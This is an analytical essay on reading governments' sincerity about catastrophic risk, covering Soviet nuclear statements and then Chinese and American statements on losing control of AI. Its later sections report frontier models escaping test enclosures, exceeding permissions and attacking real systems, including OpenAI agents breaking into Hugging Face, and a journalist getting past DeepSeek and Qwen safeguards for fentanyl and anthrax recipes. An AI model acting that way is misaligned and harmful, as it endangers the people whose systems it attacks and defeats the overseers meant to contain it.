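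Stalin's push for a Soviet bomb does not prove that his remark to Werth was a bluff, because a leader can want a weapon badly without being terrified of it. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee for an all-out effort to build one. In January 1946 he told the project's chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, to work "on a Russian scale", according to notes printed in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). His orders to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, are more revealing. During talks with the Americans in the autumn of 1945, he told Molotov to show "complete adamancy", because Moscow would achieve nothing serious if it gave in to intimidation. Stalin would have sounded confident whether or not he was afraid, so his remark to Werth was almost no evidence of what he believed, even if it was sincere.

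Western readers paid more attention to another of Stalin's answers, that there was no real danger of a new war. *Stalin's Reassuring Observations*, in The Gisborne Herald (1946), reported relief among diplomatic observers in London. The Spectator (1946) thought such relief foolish, since nobody expected a war at that moment. Its *News of the Week* (1946) added that Stalin's replies mattered only if his policy followed them.

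Mao Zedong told an American journalist in 1946 that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger", which looked terrible but could not decide a war. His private view was at least more complicated. He authorised a Chinese bomb project in January 1955, after a series of American nuclear threats that the Nuclear Museum describes. The next year, in his *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), he told party leaders that China had to have the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* recounts how China continued the project after the last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. ThePrint reports that Mao had preferred an early date for the test "since it will scare people", but after the test his government repeated that the bomb was a paper tiger.

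Mao's bravado about nuclear war was meant to discourage nuclear blackmail, but it also made him look reckless. According to a story repeated in UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964), he told a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 that China could lose 300 million people and still have many left. President Kennedy's advisers worried that such a man would be hard to deter, and considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. Yet Mao had taken several steps to avoid fighting the United States during the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, and Americans would have judged him more accurately by those steps than by what he said.

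### Khrushchev's missing missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. For the next four years Khrushchev talked as if the missiles were in mass production, and boasted that Soviet factories turned them out like sausages. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The CIA (1975) later described an enormous shortage of information as central to the dispute.

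Khrushchev had built very few ICBMs. The first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had apparently decided to wait for a better one. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers that September, and historians now usually count only four to six. The boasts were partly true for Europeans, since the Soviets also had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets.

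American officials could have learned sooner how small the Soviet ICBM force was. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the West, quoted a Soviet general as saying of that force, "we don't have a damn thing". The historian William Burr found that American intelligence left this out of its next estimate because the remark came second-hand from a man it knew nothing about. As late as September, the US Air Force's intelligence chief still argued for an estimate of about 50 launchers. He argued partly that such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy implied a substantial missile force, which was the conclusion Khrushchev wanted Americans to draw.

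Spies, intercepted communications and photographs settled the question of the missile gap by the end of 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy defence secretary, told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the new administration had realised by February or March that any gap was in America's favour. His superior, Robert McNamara, told reporters the same thing, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric made the American lead public in a speech that October.

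The bluff left Khrushchev worse off in some ways, because it had helped persuade Americans to build more missiles and its exposure revealed how weak he was. A Pentagon history that Burr summarises called the Soviet nuclear position "little short of desperate", and gave this as one reason for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. By October 1963 Moscow had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. Photographs could expose the bluff because launch pads are large and stay in one place, but a lie about how much Khrushchev feared nuclear war would have left nothing comparable to photograph.

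### Malenkov pays for a warning

On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, told voters that a new war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". He probably meant it. That month Kurchatov and three other senior nuclear scientists wrote a secret paper saying that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life on Earth impossible. In the Wilson Center's bulletin, Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok suggest that Malenkov already knew their conclusions, although the scientists finished the paper after his speech. The minister who sent the paper to Khrushchev also proposed publishing it, under the names of scientists better known abroad, as an answer to an American proposal on peaceful atomic energy.

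Khrushchev, Molotov or both seem to have blocked publication. They criticised Malenkov at a party meeting in April. He then publicly reversed his position, saying that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would end in the collapse of capitalism.

Malenkov's colleagues had several reasons for making him retract the warning. Communists were supposed to believe that they would win any future war. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone was going to die, and said it would be better to supply people with coffins now. Party leaders also thought that fear weakened their bargaining position. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group of the USSR* (1955) records Khrushchev reading out the decree that removed Malenkov, in which party leaders argued that such talk discouraged people from resisting and helped enemies who were counting on atomic blackmail. In the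 Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Khrushchev said he had feared that Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender" if Winston Churchill came to Moscow for talks.

They also wanted him out of power. The decree blamed him for failures in agriculture, his policy on Germany and his closeness to the disgraced security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, so the warning was one of many charges. A CIA study, *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)*, described power and policy as inseparable in his fall. Khrushchev soon showed that he shared Malenkov's view of the danger. In July 1955 his defence minister told President Eisenhower that he favoured abolishing nuclear weapons, and in 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable.

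Western observers saw only part of this. TIME's *The Cold War* reported that Malenkov's words were news to his own people, who had always heard that a war would destroy only capitalism. NATO (1954) found no sign that Moscow's basic hostility had changed. Both judgements were reasonable, because a government can dread a war and still be hostile.

Malenkov's warning damaged him at home, but this is evidence that he believed it only if he expected the damage. He protested that his colleagues had read the speech in advance, so he may have thought it was safe. His punishment also made later Soviet statements harder to interpret, because any official who remembered it had a reason to sound confident. A government trying to judge whether a rival's officials are as calm about AI as they sound should likewise find out what happened to the last official there who sounded alarmed.

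### A pledge and a peace campaign

In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged that his country would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. He gave up little by doing so, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, which relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. If both sides had made the same pledge and kept it, Moscow would have gained. The Reagan administration dismissed Brezhnev's pledge as propaganda and impossible to verify.

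After Germany reunified in 1990, its officials went through the East German army's files and found Warsaw Pact plans and exercises that involved early, large-scale use of nuclear weapons. This was good evidence against relying on the pledge, but it did not prove that Brezhnev wanted a nuclear war, because armies rehearse things that their governments hope to avoid. Some of the best-known plans and exercises were also older than the pledge, including a Czechoslovak plan from 1964 and a Polish exercise from 1979, and both assumed that NATO was the aggressor. A retired Soviet general told American interviewers that Brezhnev had trembled when he had to press a launch button during a 1972 exercise, and had asked for assurances that nothing real would happen. Brezhnev could have been terrified of nuclear war while his generals planned to strike first. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when it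 no longer had the stronger conventional forces, which suggests that military advantage was a large part of why Moscow had made it.

Moscow was also encouraging Western campaigns against nuclear weapons, and some of this is well documented. The Soviet Union funded the World Peace Council, an international campaigning body, and East Germany funded the West German communist party, which helped organise a 1980 petition against new American missiles. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that the service had helped pay for Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers.

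There is much less evidence that Moscow controlled the peace movement. President Reagan said in 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. The FBI reported the following year that the Soviets had tried to influence that campaign but did not control it. Soviet funding is evidence of what Moscow wanted, but most people who marched had never received any and had their own reasons to be afraid. As with nuclear winter, the Soviet authorities wanted the fear to influence foreigners, and they were less tolerant of peace campaigners at home. In August 1982 they put Sergei Batovrin, the founder of an independent peace group in Moscow, in a psychiatric hospital.

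### How Gorbachev persuaded some Americans

Political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance helps explain why Western governments discounted so many Soviet statements but eventually believed Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he calls a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. Each side cooperates only if its trust in the other exceeds some minimum. A state can earn that trust through concessions, but the separating condition applies to them too. They must give up more than an untrustworthy state would accept, without being so risky that a trustworthy state would not dare make them.

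Suppose Washington will cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that Moscow is trustworthy, and it currently puts the chance at 40 percent. It then sees Moscow make a concession that a trustworthy Soviet government would certainly make. If an untrustworthy one would certainly make it too, Washington's estimate stays at 40 percent. If an untrustworthy one would make it half the time, the estimate rises to 57 percent, which is not quite enough. If an untrustworthy one would make it only one time in ten, the estimate rises to 87 percent. But an official who started at 10 percent would reach only 53 percent after seeing that last concession, and would still refuse to cooperate.

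Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, which began in August 1985, persuaded few people in Washington, and the United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt. The Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests and could start again whenever they liked, as they did in February 1987, so an untrustworthy government could easily have made the same gesture. Yevgeny Velikhov, who had promoted Soviet research on nuclear winter, made the halt somewhat more credible in 1986 by helping to arrange for American seismologists to put instruments near the main Soviet test site.

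The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 was much harder to explain away. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Soviet government, which had resisted on-site inspection for decades, let Americans visit its missile bases at short notice and station inspectors permanently outside a missile factory. A government planning to cheat would have had good reason to refuse. Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan by the time a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan, in May 1988, about having called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Reagan said he had been talking about "another time, another era".

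On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. He promised to do this unilaterally and to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988). *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, also in the Los Angeles Times, put this at more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions there. Gorbachev also said he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks.

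American intelligence had not expected so large a cut. Two weeks earlier, analysts had predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO, and warned that the Soviets might pass off a reorganisation of their forces as a reduction. Their estimate is published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008). Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators as Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that if his office had forecast a cut of 500,000 a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". His office had struggled to get even cuts a tenth that size considered.

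Even so, the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was not persuaded. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, thought Gorbachev was creating a mood of optimism that would weaken Western resolve. Some allies worried because the public believed the speech. Italian officials told an American envoy that it would make defence spending harder to justify, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Bush and Gorbachev did not hold a summit until December 1989, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Kydd gives most weight to the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the 1988 cuts and Gorbachev's decision not to use force when Eastern Europe's communist governments collapsed. Some of these steps were enough to persuade Reagan, but the sceptics around Bush needed nearly all of them.

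### Whether poverty explains it just as well

Gorbachev may have made these concessions because he could not afford the arms race. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline did much to produce his new foreign policy, and his private remarks give their argument some support. In November 1988 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much on its military as the United States. Even while making a real concession, he hid these figures from the West because he thought publishing them would ruin that policy.

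American analysts disagreed at the time about Gorbachev's motives. In an April 1989 estimate, some called his policies largely tactical and saw a serious risk that Moscow would become combative again once its economy improved. Others believed he had rethought Soviet interests. Savranskaya and Blanton think Soviet records have proved the second group right. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed to another practical motive for his troop cuts, a shrinking pool of recruits, and asked whether Moscow would disband combat troops or construction brigades.

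Poverty explains why Gorbachev wanted military cuts better than it explains which ones he chose. A poor but hostile government could have saved money by disbanding construction brigades at home while keeping its tank divisions close to NATO. But Gorbachev withdrew some of the units that would have led an invasion. Even after the cuts, Moscow would have more conventional forces in Europe than NATO, so a cautious official could reasonably wait to see whether Gorbachev carried them out. The tank withdrawals were good evidence that he did not plan to attack, but they showed little about how much he feared nuclear war.

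Both explanations can be true. Economic trouble may have pushed Gorbachev to rethink what his country needed, and he may have sincerely believed what he concluded. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for a Soviet Union that had recovered its strength, which can't be tested because the country broke up in December 1991.

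## Reading China's statements on losing control of AI

Western governments could eventually check Gorbachev's words against the tanks he withdrew. China has taken no action on AI that foreigners can count so easily, but its officials have published many documents, some for foreigners and some for the people who carry out policy at home. Comparing the two worked well for Soviet warnings about nuclear winter, because Moscow kept most of them out of the Soviet press. Chinese regulators, by contrast, warn Chinese companies about losing control of AI in terms at least as stark as those Chinese diplomats use abroad.

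### What foreigners hear

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's plan for international rules on AI, in October 2023. He announced it at a meeting of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments meeting in Britain recognised that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

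Chinese remarks at the United Nations have been less dramatic. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the UN, urged caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Governments can create both dangers for one another even if nobody loses control of AI.

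China's main voice abroad on frontier AI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and ministry research groups. Its launch document called for early warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

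CnAISDA was plainly addressing foreigners. Its website seemed to be only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development" while the Chinese name reverses the order. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's equivalent had started with over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Singer and colleagues concluded that the Chinese government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

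### What officials and companies at home read

In 2021 an advisory body to China's science ministry published ethical norms with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The English text of Xi's 2026 speech, delivered nearly five years later, uses the same words.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI in 2018, where Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in technological competition. In July 2024, a party meeting set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation of that goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so party leaders may not have been thinking of runaway AI. The Politburo held its second session on AI in April 2025. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

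The most explicit texts come from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a voluntary safety framework with advice for Chinese developers, the organisations that use their products and the officials who supervise them. The Straits Times summarises the wording of the first two. The preface to the third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), takes up questions from Xi's Shanghai speech.

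| Edition | Wording on losing control |
|---|---|
| **1.0, September 2024** | Future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| **2.0, September 2025** | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before doing such things. "Preventing loss of control" becomes part of a governing principle |
| **3.0, September 2026** | The principle stays. AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and people should watch whether its pace and direction escape human control |

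The warnings have become more immediate. A commentary on the regulator's website explained that the 2025 principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 edition (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). But TC260 builds each edition on the one before, so the three are not independent judgements. The 2026 edition also calls innovation in AI the "first priority".

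Chinese officials have repeated the warning to the domestic press. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a cybersecurity official at the regulator, listed five AI dangers for reporters. She said that frontier models had escaped test enclosures and attacked real systems, and that the extreme risk of losing control required great vigilance, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

State media did not use the new framework to frighten the public. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report for ordinary readers, covered contaminated training data, hidden software back doors and emergency procedures, but not loss of control.

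### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released the third framework, the regulator's magazine published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated the essay's opening, which presents Xi's guidance on AI, starting with the point that AI is a strategic industry.

JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the six risks Chen identified:

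- Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to undermine the political system.
- New American models make hacking faster and cheaper.
- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products.
- Certain countries restrict technology exports in the name of national security.
- Opaque algorithms and outdated laws make society harder to govern.
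- AI is changing how wars are fought.

None of the six is AI escaping human control. In almost all of them, the danger comes from people who use AI or withhold it. Chen had probably heard of the problem, because he was writing two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and less than two weeks after Wang had warned about such incidents. His list is some evidence that his ministry ranks loss of control below spying and subversion. It is weaker evidence of the leadership's view, because worrying about spies is part of a state security minister's job.

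His proposed remedies don't show whether he was worried about losing control of AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted quicker legislation, more research on chips and software, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. Early warnings would be useful if AI escaped, but they would also be useful against all the risks he did list.

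### Why texts for insiders deserve more weight

A government has little to lose if foreigners overreact to a danger it has exaggerated. But if it exaggerates to its own regulators, they may hold back companies it wants to succeed. Officials also need to know which dangers their superiors take seriously, and false guidance would waste their time.

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. Suppose also that worried leaders would mention human control in an international speech 95 percent of the time, and unworried leaders who wanted goodwill would do so 85 percent of the time. Hearing the speech should then raise the analyst's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. If worried leaders would mention the danger in domestic guidance 80 percent of the time and unworried leaders 40 percent, reading that guidance should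 raise the estimate from 50 to 67 percent.

The second pair of numbers may be too generous, because the frameworks also have foreign readers. TC260 publishes the third in Chinese and English in a single document. It also supplied an English text of the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which it presented as a way of implementing Xi's international initiative. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found a more explicit motive in an official commentary on the 2025 edition, which said the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. And because the frameworks are voluntary, an exaggerated warning in one of them would not restrict companies much. Secret orders to ministries would be far better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

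### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so a promise of "AI *anquan*" in an official text may mean keeping AI from harming people, protecting computers from hackers, or protecting the Communist Party from criticism.

In standards issued in 2025, the regulator lists 31 risks and tells developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. Colville points out in another China Media Project article that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Sample questions from a body involved in the drafting treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully report thousands of safety tests without having checked whether its AI would resist being switched off.

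The word for loss of control, *shikong*, is more specific, which makes it a useful term for foreign readers to look for, but its meaning still depends on context. TC260's description of AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control can hardly refer to censorship. However, the "operational loss of control" in the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents could include an ordinary malfunction.

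### What Chinese developers test

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments. Singer and colleagues think this showed international ideas about safety spreading within China. Colville is more doubtful, because ten of the 17 also helped write the standards that put political risks first. By the time of the Paris summit, only three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed the international commitments agreed in Seoul in 2024.

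Late in 2025, Colville also used a simple trick to get instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek-R1, and similar recipes from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. This took about five minutes, whereas British government testers had needed up to seven hours with some other models. DeepSeek's own figures showed that users could defeat its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models, though the company said that an additional control system had solved the problem. These are serious failures, but they concern people misusing AI, and whether a model refuses such requests doesn't show whether it would try to escape from a test enclosure.

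Chinese research on AI's dangers has grown quickly. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. The podcast's host put the output of English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Some of the Chinese papers examine loss of control directly, including a 2024 study of whether AI systems could copy themselves.

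But papers and pledges cost little compared with training a frontier model. They also don't show how much money, staff time or computing power a company devotes to containing its own systems, which would be much better evidence that its managers were afraid.

### The dispute over sincerity

The case for sincerity rests largely on people who worried about AI catastrophe before the government said much about it. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found a group of scientists and former officials whose concern seemed genuine. They thought the Politburo's 2025 language might show that this group was influencing the leadership. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) were still cautious about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which had leading experts but faced obstacles to turning its ambitions into influence.

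Colville thinks the government mostly wants status. China's 2017 AI plan named a stronger international position as the main benefit of the technology, ahead of security and economic growth. More recently, the government set a target of 70 percent AI penetration of the economy and society within two years. He argues that the government's priorities are clearest when safety conflicts with strategy, and his best example is that Chinese companies release models for anyone to download.

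A government that feared losing control of its companies' models would have good reason to restrict open releases, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister close to CnAISDA, has defended open models on the grounds that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Beijing may also think today's models are too weak to be worth restricting. Its support for open releases is therefore only moderate evidence that it does not fear losing control, though it is strong evidence that it values commercial success and influence.

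Some Chinese officials may trust the state to stop any runaway AI. Lily Kuo of the New York Times, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), suggests that Beijing could "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up those responsible. An official who believed this could sincerely call for human control of AI without worrying about losing it. But this belief is hard to reconcile with the regulator's own scenario of AI that copies itself, since a Chinese blackout would not delete copies on foreign servers.

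Two articles from 2026 show why it helps to ask whether a writer gains from a warning. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) appeared in July on the website of the party's main theoretical journal and asked who should take the blame if AI escaped control. Zhong called the risk real and used the OpenAI incident to argue that the United States paid too little attention to safety, which a party writer could say about a rival without losing anything.

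In October Hu Naying, a researcher at CAICT, a state institute, made more awkward admissions in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026). She wrote that CAICT had repeated some of the tests, and that certain frontier models had exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems. She conceded that China's methods for testing highly autonomous models and monitoring them after release needed work. Yet she thought the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, and noted that some tests were run without safeguards that ordinary users would have. Her article deserves more weight than Zhong's because it criticises China's preparations and does not exaggerate the danger.

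### How Americans have read the record

Some Americans who work on AI safety take the Chinese statements largely at face value. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argued more carefully that Chinese documents had started to use the ambiguous Chinese word for safety to cover international concerns too.

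The Trump administration has mostly objected to the kind of cooperation on offer, without judging whether China is afraid. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. At the Security Council in 2025, China supported a central role for the UN, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. An American could hold that view and still believe what the Chinese frameworks say. Singer and colleagues report another American worry, that joint technical work on safety could improve China's military technology.

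Many Americans also assume that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. The technology analyst Alvin Wang Graylin dismisses this as "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Beijing's conduct in September 2026 gave his view little support. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes Chen's warnings alongside China's refusal to slow down. But the best-known American proposal, Amodei's, would also have kept the chip controls, so Beijing was rejecting unequal terms.

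### Whether safety talk is really about chips

A more hostile reading is that China talks about AI safety to get American chip controls relaxed. Chinese officials repeatedly raise the two subjects together. Xi followed his sentence on human control with a complaint about stretching national security too far, Zhong's article ended with the same complaint, and Wang and Chen both listed export controls among the dangers.

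The dates count against the strongest version of this charge. The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Fu Ying had led work on principles calling for safe and controllable AI by 2019, and the science ministry issued its norms on human control in 2021. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that Fu leads, began talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in October 2019, three years before the main controls. Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei when the talks began, so some people may have been thinking about chips.

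Later dates are less helpful. TC260 first described AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, nearly two years after the main export controls. ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit and the first government safety institutes all appeared in between, so Beijing could have been reacting to the export controls, to better AI or to other governments.

Frightening Americans would also be an odd way to get more chips. Someone convinced that powerful AI could escape has a new reason to keep chips away from a rival's laboratories, as Amodei's essay shows. The tactic would make sense if Beijing offered restraint in return for chips, but Wang listed loss of control and export controls as separate dangers and proposed no such exchange. The chip controls probably explain China's complaints about them and some of its enthusiasm for global rules, but not why a regulator would advise Chinese companies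 to prepare for AI that copies itself.

### Scientists, ministries and leaders

The evidence of real fear is strongest for a small group of scientists. Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured computer scientists, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. In 2026 he argued for putting safety first in an interview with a commentator from the party's newspaper, though China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview with a note that the views might not be China Daily's. These men gain some prestige abroad from such warnings, but they have repeated them for years, including to Chinese audiences.

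Even they worry about more than runaway AI. Yao met Western scientists in London in April 2026, and their joint statement was about people using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited skills could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

China's ministries differ in how much they worry about losing control of AI. In three successive frameworks, the internet regulator has treated loss of control as a danger worth planning for, and its officials have said so to Chinese reporters. That is reasonable evidence that the regulator is concerned, although it spends much of its effort on political content. Chen's six risks suggest that the security ministry is more afraid of what foreigners and dissidents will do with AI than of losing control of it. An American negotiator might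 hear real worry about loss of control from one Chinese official and little interest from the next, and both could be sincere.

Less is on record from top leaders. They have endorsed human control in general terms and asked for emergency systems, while pushing companies and provinces to adopt AI quickly. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), scholars' debates had limited influence on policy and the regulator was in no hurry to write new binding rules. The frameworks are voluntary and Xi's speech promised no slowdown, so leaders could have approved the statements so far whether they put the chance of losing control at 1 percent or 20 percent.

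## Reading American statements, and how Beijing answered them

An analyst in Beijing learns more by comparing what American leaders have said over time than by comparing what they tell foreigners with what they tell Americans, because both audiences usually hear the same speeches. The American government warned the world about AI in 2023, but its president called the danger a hoax in 2026, even though AI systems had by then become far more capable and had broken into real companies' computers. Better news about the technology cannot explain the change, so the cause is probably the people in charge and what they wanted.

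### Warnings under Biden

In September 2023 President Joe Biden told the UN General Assembly that AI held both enormous potential and enormous peril. The executive order he signed on 30 October, which Trump revoked on returning to office, listed AI that evades human control through deception among the serious risks. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that some AI threats could endanger humanity's existence. She added that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

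Biden seems to have been sincere. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Few aides would invent such an undignified reason for a president's concern, even though they like to make him look engaged.

Beijing still had grounds for suspicion. Thirteen days before Biden signed the order, his administration tightened controls on AI chip sales to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces those controls partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently. Some of the officials involved had a background in catastrophic risk, including Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Real fear of AI therefore probably helped produce the policy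 that made Chinese officials doubt American warnings.

### Confidence since the Paris summit

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also warned that when a large established company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Chinese commentators raised much the same question about Anthropic nineteen months later.

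Vance sounded less sure of himself that May, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He would have had no need to mention China if he thought the danger was imaginary. His answer is closer to the reasoning of a government that is frightened of AI but keeps racing because it doubts its rival would stop. This is some evidence that his Paris speech overstated his confidence.

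The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference that month complained that this sentence made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

American officials disagreed about what winning the race would mean. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction". In line with these statements, the administration moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports.

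Those sales are better evidence of what American officials believed than any speech. An official who pretended to be calm but expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful within a few years would have been reluctant to sell China the means to build it. The officials who eased the ban probably did believe that such AI was a long way off. Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market may also have swayed them.

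### Testing the president's confidence

Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 went further than anything Vance had said in Paris. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also called a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said it pleased only China.

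A wish to avoid encouraging China is a poor explanation for Trump calling the danger a hoax, even if he was worried about it. He could have discouraged China just by saying that the United States would never slow down, and the day before he had told reporters that the country was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He wrote the posts in reply to Americans who wanted more regulation.

With congressional elections seven weeks away, he may have been thinking of voters, but the posts could have lost him support because many voters in both parties disliked data centres. The industry was more receptive. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to his inauguration fund, and a new political fund backed by an OpenAI founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised over $100 million for candidates who favoured AI.

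He may also have believed what he wrote. In February 2024, when he was out of office, he told Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing there was, but he was mainly talking about faked videos. On the day of the "hoax" post, he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was recording a podcast and put him on speaker. The two agreed that people were too alarmed, though the call was not private.

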